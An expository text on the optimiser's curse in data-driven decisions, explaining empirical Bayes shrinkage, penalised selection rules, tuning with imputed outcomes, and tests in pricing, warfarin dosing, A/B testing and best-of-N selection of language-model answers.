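An analyst can shrink estimates without specifying a prior. The analyst divides each estimate by its standard error to get z, and p(z) is the density of all the z values. *Tweedie's formula* then gives the posterior mean, in standard errors, as z plus the slope of log p(z). *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes its use in genetics, where studies estimate the effects of many genetic variants at once. In the ten-option example, z has a variance of 5/4, so the slope is −0.8z and the formula gives 0.2z, as before.

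Errors in an estimated prior matter less for choosing an option than for forecasting its value. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) shows that as the number of units grows, regret from selecting by empirical Bayes estimates shrinks faster than the errors in the estimates themselves. A small error in the prior changes the choice only between nearly tied options, so a wrong choice adds little regret.

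None of this helps the clinic much, because two doses are too few to estimate a prior from. The clinic must find a prior elsewhere, and its choice of dose depends on that prior. With a prior standard deviation of 3 points, shrinkage leads it to choose 35 mg if the prior mean is above about 7.8 and 50 mg if it is below.

### When the prior is wrong

A prior that is too wide brings part of the bias back. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that with a very flat prior, posterior means are almost the same as the raw estimates. This is harmless only if the true costs vary that widely, because noise seldom decides the choice between options that far apart. Suppose the decision maker in the ten-option example believes the prior standard deviation is 4 when it is 1. B becomes 0.8, and the average forecast for the best-looking noisy option is −2.75. Its true cost still averages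 −0.69, so disappointment averages about 2.06 instead of zero.

A poor choice of weight can do less harm. In the example with one noisy option, a prior standard deviation of 2 instead of 1 gives B = 0.5 and an average regret of 0.165. Any weight from 0 up to 1 gives lower regret than the plain rule, provided the prior mean is right.

An error in the prior mean can do more harm. If the decision maker assumes a mean of m for the noisy option when the true mean is 0, shrinkage adds 0.8m to that option's score, acting as a constant penalty or discount. An error of 0.1 raises average regret by only 0.001, but an error of 1 raises it from 0.127 to 0.229. If the error exceeds about 1.05, roughly one prior standard deviation, shrinkage does worse than the plain rule.

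Such errors arise when noisy options differ systematically from precise ones. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) discusses a search for neighbourhoods where poor children have good prospects. These neighbourhoods tend to have few low-income children, so their estimates are noisy. Shrinking all estimates towards one overall mean therefore moves many of the best neighbourhoods too far down, and can lead to worse choices than the raw estimates would. Letting the prior depend on the standard error corrects this. Hull and Kolesár warn of the opposite pattern in schools, since good schools may attract more students and so have more precise estimates.

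Even a prior with the right mean and spread can be wrong about how options are related. Senn imagines measuring the activity of p similar drugs. The prior for each drug's true activity has mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement noise has variance ½. The highest measurement is 3 and the others average 1. If the true activities are independent, the posterior mean for the drug that measured 3 is 2, whatever the value of p.

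Now suppose the drugs belong to one chemical class with its own unknown average. If every drug in the class has the same true activity, the best drug's posterior mean is 1.6 with two drugs and about 1.0 with a hundred. If a quarter of the prior variance is between classes and three quarters is within them, the best drug's posterior mean is about 2.2 with a hundred drugs. All these models make the same predictions about any single drug, so data on one drug could not distinguish between the models. Senn finds this dependence on the prior "disturbing".

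The other assumptions matter less. Hull and Kolesár show that shrinkage based on normal distributions often works well even when the true effects are not normal, or when the analyst regards them as fixed instead of random. This result concerns average performance over many similar decisions, such as classifying every school in a district. They don't recommend shrinkage for estimating the effect of one particular teacher.

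*Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice* (2022) compares the worst-case regret of two rules for choosing a treatment for each group of patients. One uses only that group's results, and the other first shrinks the groups' estimates towards their average. The shrinkage rule needs a limit on how much the true effects vary between groups. If that limit is correct and all groups have equally noisy estimates, the shrinkage rule always has the lower worst-case regret.

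### Ranking options without a prior

Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy with a question about its probability distributions: "where do you get these pdf's?" His alternative requires only an estimate, a width and a limit on acceptable cost. An option's *robustness* is the number of widths by which its estimate could be too low before its true cost exceeded the limit:

robustness(i) = (limit − μ̂(i)) / width(i)

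It is zero if the estimate is already above the limit. The decision maker picks the option with the highest robustness.

With one standard error as the width, if the clinic can accept 10 points, robustness is (10 − 7)/1 = 3 for 35 mg and (10 − 5)/5 = 1 for 50 mg, so it picks 35 mg. If it can accept only 6 points, robustness is 0 for 35 mg and 0.2 for 50 mg, so it picks 50 mg. The choice switches at a limit of 7.5 points. A demanding target can therefore justify a gamble on the poorly documented dose, which a fixed penalty of two standard errors would rule out.

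Ben-Haim's rule is in effect a penalised rule whose multiplier depends on the limit. It picks the option with the lowest estimate plus h widths, where h is the largest multiplier that keeps some option within the limit. At a limit of 7.5, h is 0.5, and each dose's estimate plus 0.5 widths is exactly 7.5.

Ben-Haim proves that the most robust option is also the one most likely to meet the target if true costs are distributed around the estimates, with the same shape for every option and spreads proportional to the widths. The analyst does not need to know the shape or the constant of proportionality. But it is a strong assumption that true costs are centred on the estimates. In the ten-option example, the true cost of the best-looking noisy option is on average 2.75 above its estimate, and calculating that figure required a prior. The rule is also designed to meet a target, not to minimise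 regret. An option with a known cost just within the target has unlimited robustness, so the rule ranks it above a noisy one that is probably much cheaper.

### Hybrid shrinkage at Meta

Technology companies can draw priors from the thousands of *A/B tests* they run, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product. They face the optimiser's curse because they launch the changes that do well in these tests. Researchers at Meta developed a form of shrinkage for this problem. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) described it briefly in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, and Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) wrote a longer paper with the same title.

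Ordinary shrinkage, which they call global, uses one prior variance τ² for all experiments, estimated from past ones. Hybrid shrinkage replaces it with a separate value for each experiment:

(estimate² + τ²)/4

The prior mean is zero, meaning no effect, so under hybrid shrinkage a large estimate increases its own prior variance and shrinks less. With τ = 1 and a standard error of 2, global shrinkage turns estimates of 3 and 10 into 0.6 and 2, while hybrid shrinkage turns them into about 1.2 and 8.6. Hybrid shrinkage keeps a true breakthrough from being shrunk away, but it corrects too little if such breakthroughs don't occur. In the ten-option example, where the normal prior is right, hybrid shrinkage would move an estimate of −3.44 only to −1.53, although the true cost averages −0.69.

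Mudd and colleagues find the same trade-off in simulations where they select experiments whose measured effect is significant at the 5% level. Global shrinkage is best when its prior is correct, but can do worse than the raw estimates when a few effects are far larger than a normal prior allows. Hybrid shrinkage does better than the raw estimates in that case, and also when the prior mean is wrong.

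They then used 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on a new sample. Each experiment had about 940 units (single users or groups of users). They measured how far each method's estimate from the first experiment was from the result of the second.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean absolute error × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 92% | 1.280 |
| Global shrinkage | 91% | 1.121 |
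| Hybrid shrinkage | 91% | 1.012 |

The coverage figures come from the 2025 account. Hybrid shrinkage reduces the error by 21% compared with the raw estimate and by 10% compared with global shrinkage. Part of the remaining error comes from noise in the second experiment rather than from the method.

Both papers evaluate estimates rather than the choices made from them. The simulations select experiments by their raw estimates, and the three methods differ only in the effects they report afterwards, so all three have the same regret. The 2026 paper proposes showing staff the shrunken estimates instead of the raw ones, which could change launch decisions, but it doesn't measure whether those decisions would be better. Hybrid shrinkage never changes the order of estimates with equal standard errors, so it could help staff pick the best of several changes only when the standard errors differ.

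## Setting the size of the penalty, and measured results

The penalised rule needs two multipliers, λ₁ for the standard error and λ₂ for the average distance to the records behind an estimate. The records do not directly show which values are best.

### Why held-out records are not enough

Analysts usually set numbers like the penalty's size by *validation*. They hold back some records, fit a model to the rest under each candidate setting, and choose the setting whose predictions best match the held-back outcomes. This works for predictions because every held-back record contains the outcome being predicted. Bertsimas and McCord point out that it fails for decisions. If a setting leads to a dose of 50 mg for a patient who took 35 mg, the record doesn't show what 50 mg would have done.

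The clinic could evaluate the rule using only held-out patients who took the dose it picks. But if the clinic holds out half its records, only eight held-out patients took 50 mg, so the standard error for that dose is about 7 points. If the analyst knows how likely each past decision was, weighting the matching records by the inverse of that probability gives an unbiased estimate. The estimate is very noisy when there are many options, and if doses vary continuously, almost no patient will have taken exactly the proposed dose.

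Validation is also pointless if the clinic makes only one choice. Without bias bounds, any λ₁ above 0.5 leads to 35 mg and any λ₁ below 0.5 leads to 50 mg. Choosing the λ₁ whose dose did better in the held-out records is therefore the same as applying the plain rule to those records. Tuning can help only when the same multiplier is used for many different choices, such as doses for thousands of patients.

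### Multipliers from theory

The regret theorem gives both multipliers, but they are usually too cautious. For the clinic's small tree, λ₁ was about 5.7 and the guaranteed bound was above the highest possible cost. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) replaces the finite-sample bounds of earlier work with an *asymptotic* bound, which is approximately valid when there is plenty of data. Asymptotic bounds are usually tighter, but they are least reliable in small samples, where the penalty matters most.

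The multiplier can also be a round number. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) uses a multiplier of 3 to choose control actions from logs of past runs. If the model's uncertainty estimates are right, this gives 99.87% confidence for one action fixed in advance. But the search compares several hundred actions, and the paper notes that the figure does not apply to all of them together. With 300 independent errors, the chance that at least one exceeds three standard errors in the harmful direction would be about a third. Similar actions have similar errors, so the real chance is lower but hard to calculate.

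*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) compares policies on two measures instead of fixing one multiplier. The first is expected improvement, and the second is the *z-score*, which is the improvement divided by its standard error. A policy is dropped if another beats it on one measure and at least matches it on the other. Suppose policy A is expected to reduce costs by 3 points with a standard error of 2, and policy B by 2 points with a standard error of 0.8. Their z-scores are 1.5 and 2.5, so both are kept and the decision maker has to choose between them. A third policy that reduces costs by 1.5 points with a standard error of 1 is dropped, because B is better on both measures.

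### Tuning on imputed outcomes

Bertsimas and McCord also suggest fitting a second model to the held-out records and using it to fill in (*impute*) the missing outcomes. The analyst then keeps the multipliers that lead to the lowest predicted cost. In their experiments they minimise the sum of this predicted cost and the mean squared error of the predictions. The multipliers don't affect the predictions, so in practice the choice between them depends on the predicted cost.

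The second model has to be fitted to different records. If the first model were used to evaluate its own choices, λ₁ = λ₂ = 0 would always score best, because the plain rule picks whatever that model predicts to be cheapest. The second model has different chance errors, but it may have the same biases. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that the curse returns when the two models share biases, even if past decisions were random and the analyst splits the data.

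In one of their examples, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with its intensity and then falls sharply to zero at full intensity. If the benefit peaks at 1 when intensity is 90%, a straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data at every intensity, predicts a benefit of 0.95 at full intensity, where the true benefit is zero. Yet the line's mean squared error is only about 0.03. A second line fitted to other records would be identical, so it would also favour full intensity. The linear version of the penalised rule would make the same mistake, because its width is zero when data are unlimited.

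The other example uses a correctly specified model. An outcome depends on a personal characteristic x, with coefficient b, and not on whether the person lives in location A or B. Nearly everyone in the records lives in B, so an effect of x everywhere is hard to distinguish from an effect of x in B alone. Ridge regression splits b equally between these two effects. The model then predicts that people with low x would do better in A, and that moving them there would raise the average outcome by about 0.2b, when the true gain is zero. New samples produce nearly the same split, so the prediction is stable and looks reliable.

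Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 locations in the United States. They generated employment outcomes so that no assignment could raise expected total employment, yet evaluations that used imputed outcomes showed gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22% to 75% using similar methods. The simulation doesn't prove that the published gains were illusory, and one of the teams behind those studies has since developed estimates that don't rely on imputation.

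Bastani and colleagues reviewed a sample of 55 *Management Science* papers that estimated a model, optimised a decision and reported the improvement. They found that 53 used imputed outcomes, and in 35 of these the same fitted model both chose the decision and evaluated it.

An imputing model that underestimates the cost of rarely tried options biases tuning towards small multipliers. If the analyst knows the probabilities of past decisions, *doubly robust* estimation avoids this bias. It corrects the imputed outcomes with the weighted errors on matching records, so it stays unbiased even if the imputing model is wrong.

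### Prices for five products

In their two experiments, Bertsimas and McCord use imputed outcomes for tuning but not for measuring the results. They wrote the demand equations for the pricing test, so they could calculate the true expected revenue of any prices.

The simulated shop sells five products, some of them substitutes and others complements. Two outside factors, such as the weather, influence both demand and past prices. Past prices average about $10 with a standard deviation of about $10, and demand for each product has random noise with a standard deviation of 50 units. Each method's prices can be at most $50. For each sample size, Bertsimas and McCord averaged results over 100 simulated sets of records.

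With 2,000 records, the penalised random forest earned $270 more on average than the plain one, a difference much too consistent to be due to chance. The unpenalised tree and lasso earned too little to appear on the published chart. A linear model such as the lasso is a poor fit for this problem because revenue rises with price and then falls.

The $270 gain is only about 0.4% of the maximum revenue in average circumstances, which is about $61,600 when calculated from the demand equations.

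The best prices are about $37 to $40, nearly three standard deviations above the average past price. For any one product, only about three to six of the 2,000 records have a price that high. A very large penalty would do great harm by keeping prices near the customary $10, where revenue is only about $23,800. But a price of $50 for every product is too high and brings in about $52,800. The penalty may have helped by discouraging prices above the best ones, although Bertsimas and McCord do not examine this.

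### Warfarin doses for real patients

The second test uses records of 5,410 real patients whose best stable dose doctors had found by trial. Bertsimas and McCord hid these doses from the methods and simulated the rest:

1. A simulated doctor gives each patient a weekly dose that averages 30 mg plus 15 mg for each standard deviation of body-mass index, with random variation of 8 mg.
2. The recorded response is the difference between this dose and the patient's best dose, plus noise with a standard deviation of 20 mg, capped at 40 mg in either direction.
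3. Each method learns from up to 4,000 such records and prescribes doses for the other 1,410 patients.
4. The score is the mean squared difference between the prescribed and the best doses, averaged over 100 repetitions.

With all 4,000 records, the penalty reduced the error of all three models:

| Model | Reduction in mean squared error | Reduction in its square root |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 2.2% | 1.1% |
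| Random forest | 8.6% | 4.4% |
| Lasso | 0.5% | 0.3% |

All three improvements are statistically significant. The square root is easier to interpret because it is in milligrams, and by that measure even the forest's gain is modest. For the tree, the penalty helped most with the fewest records. The penalised forest did best with fewer records and the penalised lasso with many.

Bertsimas and McCord then varied both multipliers for the forest. Every combination they tried beat the unpenalised forest except λ₁ = 100 with λ₂ = 0. At that setting the penalty on width outweighs almost any difference in predicted response, so the rule picks whichever dose has the most precise estimate. The result suggests rough tuning is good enough for this problem, but it doesn't show that a moderate penalty is safe in general. With one noisy option and one known option, even a penalty of one standard error can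 raise average regret.

The test also fits the method's assumptions in two ways that real records may not. The simulated doctors choose doses using only body-mass index, which is calculated from recorded height and weight, so no hidden factor influences both dose and response. The noise is also equally large for every patient, apart from the effect of the cap.

### When the uncertainty is misjudged

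A hidden cause can make the penalised rule worse as data accumulate, because extra records shrink the protective penalty without reducing the bias. Suppose doctors gave 50 mg only to patients who looked robust, which makes the recorded cost of that dose 6 points too low on average. The true costs are again 8 points for 35 mg and 11 for 50 mg, and the width is two standard errors with no bias bound. With 16 records on 50 mg, the clinic picks that dose in about 16% of data sets and has an expected regret of 0.5 points. With 400 records, it picks 50 mg in 98% of data sets and has an expected regret of 2.9 points.

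The variance may also be wrong. Bertsimas and McCord assume that it is the same for every record unless the analyst knows better. If it is constant, its exact value hardly matters, because tuning λ₁ can make up for an error in it. But suppose individual costs have a standard deviation of 40 points on 50 mg and 20 on 35 mg, and the clinic uses 20 for both. The width for 50 mg is then one standard error instead of two, and expected regret without hidden bias rises from 0.05 points to about 0.4. The pricing problem is similar, because the same noise in demand causes four times as much noise in revenue at a price of $40 as at $10.

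The bias term requires L, the limit on how fast costs change between similar cases. Records can give a lower bound on L but not an upper bound, because costs could always change suddenly between recorded cases. In the earlier tree example with 16 records on 50 mg, the totals for the patient weighing 100 kg are 9 + 3L for 35 mg and 15 + L for 50 mg. The rule prescribes 35 mg if the analyst sets L below 3 and 50 mg if the analyst sets L above 3.

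Resampling the records can make intervals too narrow where data are sparse. Bastani and colleagues explain that many models pull their estimates towards a default value in such regions, which makes the estimates stable but biased. In the clinic example, with a prior standard deviation of 3 points, the shrunken estimate for 50 mg gives its data a weight of only 26%, so it varies by just 1.3 points between samples. The posterior standard deviation, which also counts the uncertainty about the true cost, is 2.6 points. For 35 mg the two figures are 0.90 and 0.95. Resampling would therefore understate the uncertainty by half for 50 mg, the poorly documented dose, but only slightly for 35 mg.

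### Calibrated prediction regions

Conformal prediction sets the size of a prediction region from the model's errors on held-out cases, so it requires neither a variance nor a correct model. Patel and Tewari extend it to predictions of whole functions, such as the temperature at every point of an object. An analyst can observe a function only up to some level of detail, so they add a margin for the finer detail. The slowest-shrinking form of this margin falls to a quarter of its size when the level of detail doubles.

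If the cost has a suitable shape and changes by at most L per unit of prediction error, the lowest worst-case cost exceeds the lowest true cost by at most L times the region's diameter. The probability that this bound holds equals the region's coverage. Patel and Tewari report better designs than the plain rule gives in two tasks, one of which is distinguishing quantum states.

However, the coverage is an average over all cases. In the clinic's records, 96% of patients took 35 mg, so a 90% region could miss the outcome of every patient on 50 mg and still reach its target by covering about 94% of the others. The guarantee also fails if a new rule prescribes 50 mg more often than the doctors did, because new cases then no longer resemble the held-out ones.

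### Controlling regret without calibrated errors

*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) addresses models that usually predict well but have no useful error bound. For example, a bound derived from a smoothness constant may be so much larger than the typical error that planning for it is useless. For each possible error size, the method measures the gap between a decision's worst-case cost and the lowest worst-case cost any decision could achieve. It keeps this gap small for all sizes at once.

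Suppose each of the clinic's estimates may be off by up to h standard errors. The worst-case cost is then 7 + h for 35 mg and 5 + 5h for 50 mg, so the higher dose has the lower worst case when h is below 0.5. Choosing 35 mg raises the worst-case cost by at most 2 points, when h = 0. Choosing 50 mg raises it by 4h − 2 points when h is above 0.5, which reaches 10 points at h = 3. If h could be anything from 0 to 3, the clinic should pick 35 mg, because its largest possible increase is smaller.

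So the clinic doesn't have to choose a single multiplier, but the range still matters. If h could not exceed 1, choosing 50 mg would give up at most 2 points, and the case for 35 mg would disappear. The gap also differs from ordinary regret because it compares worst cases rather than true costs. If the true cost of 50 mg were 4 points, picking 35 mg would still lose 4. Kurtz and van Parys report that their method balanced average and worst-case results better than other robust methods in their experiments.

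Their method generalises one that Lepskii published in 1993 for estimates that depend on an unknown constant, such as the share of corrupted records. The analyst lists possible values of the constant and computes an estimate and an interval for each, with wider intervals for larger values. The analyst then chooses the smallest value whose interval shares a point with the intervals for all larger values. The resulting estimate's error is at most about twice the margin available to someone who knew the constant. However, the analyst cannot use that margin as a penalty, because calculating it requires knowing the constant.

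### Recent tests of related methods

*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (Guo, 2026) applies the penalty to problems with several decisions in a row. The method fits one model to records from the target task and related tasks. It then subtracts a multiple of the posterior standard deviation from each action's posterior mean, and considers only actions that the records support. Guo notes that the resulting score is a valid lower confidence bound only under further statistical assumptions.

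On data from human decision-making, the method had a higher average expected payoff than either learning from the task's own records alone or adding the same number of related tasks at random. These comparisons test the choice of related tasks, so they do not show how much the penalty contributed.

Accounting for uncertainty can also lead to more exploration. *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026) uses old data to decide how much an algorithm should explore when it makes repeated choices. It compares a plug-in rule, which treats the estimates from the old data as exact, with a rule that accounts for their uncertainty. The second rule explored more and had lower average regret. It also roughly halved the variance of regret across trials, from 1,137 to 573 for UCB and from 869 to 363 for Thompson sampling, which picks options at random according to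 how likely each is to be best. The second rule does not add a width to each option, so the result supports accounting for uncertainty in general more than it supports the penalty.

### Choosing among a language model's answers

In *best-of-N* selection, a language model writes N answers to a question, a second model called a *reward model* scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The score is an imperfect estimate of quality, so this is the plain rule applied to values rather than costs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) compares best-of-N selection with a penalised version.

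Their penalty measures how unfamiliar an answer is. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's error tends to be larger on unusual answers, and the rule subtracts a multiple of that error from the score. The penalty is not a statistical width, because it isn't guaranteed to cover the error in the score.

Yu and colleagues generated answers with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and trained the penalty only on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N for each method and at N = 512.

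| Test | Selection by | At the best N | At N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Score | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | Score minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| GSM8K | Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | Score | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| MATH-500 | Score minus penalty | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| MATH-500 | Penalty alone | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Score | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Score minus penalty | 18.5 | 11.0 |
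| BIG-Bench Hard | Penalty alone | 22.9 | 22.1 |

Under the plain rule, a large N lowers accuracy because a longer list is more likely to contain a wrong answer with a very high score. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, detailed but incorrect solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

On the two harder tests, the reward model was so unreliable that including its scores made the results worse. The penalty worked better alone, which meant picking the most typical answer. This resembles choosing the option with the most records while ignoring the recorded costs, and it likewise depends on typical answers being fairly good.

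In another version of the experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a network with random weights, and varied the weight on the penalty from 0 (score alone) to 1 (penalty alone). On GSM8K, accuracy at the best N fell steadily, from 78.9% without the penalty to 78.1% at a weight of 0.8 and 77.0% at a weight of 1. With the original features, it rose to 82.1% at a weight of 0.8. The random-feature penalty still helped at N = 512, which is far too large, where it raised accuracy from 71.2% to as much as 74.9%. Yu and colleagues conclude that random features carry too little information about which answers are unusual in a way that matters.

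The larger networks reproduced the reward model's features more accurately than the smaller ones, with an error of about 0.13 compared with 0.24 to 0.28, but they made a worse penalty. Accuracy at the best N was about 80% with the larger networks and 82% with the smaller ones. The larger networks also reproduced the features of unusual answers well, so the penalty no longer singled those answers out.
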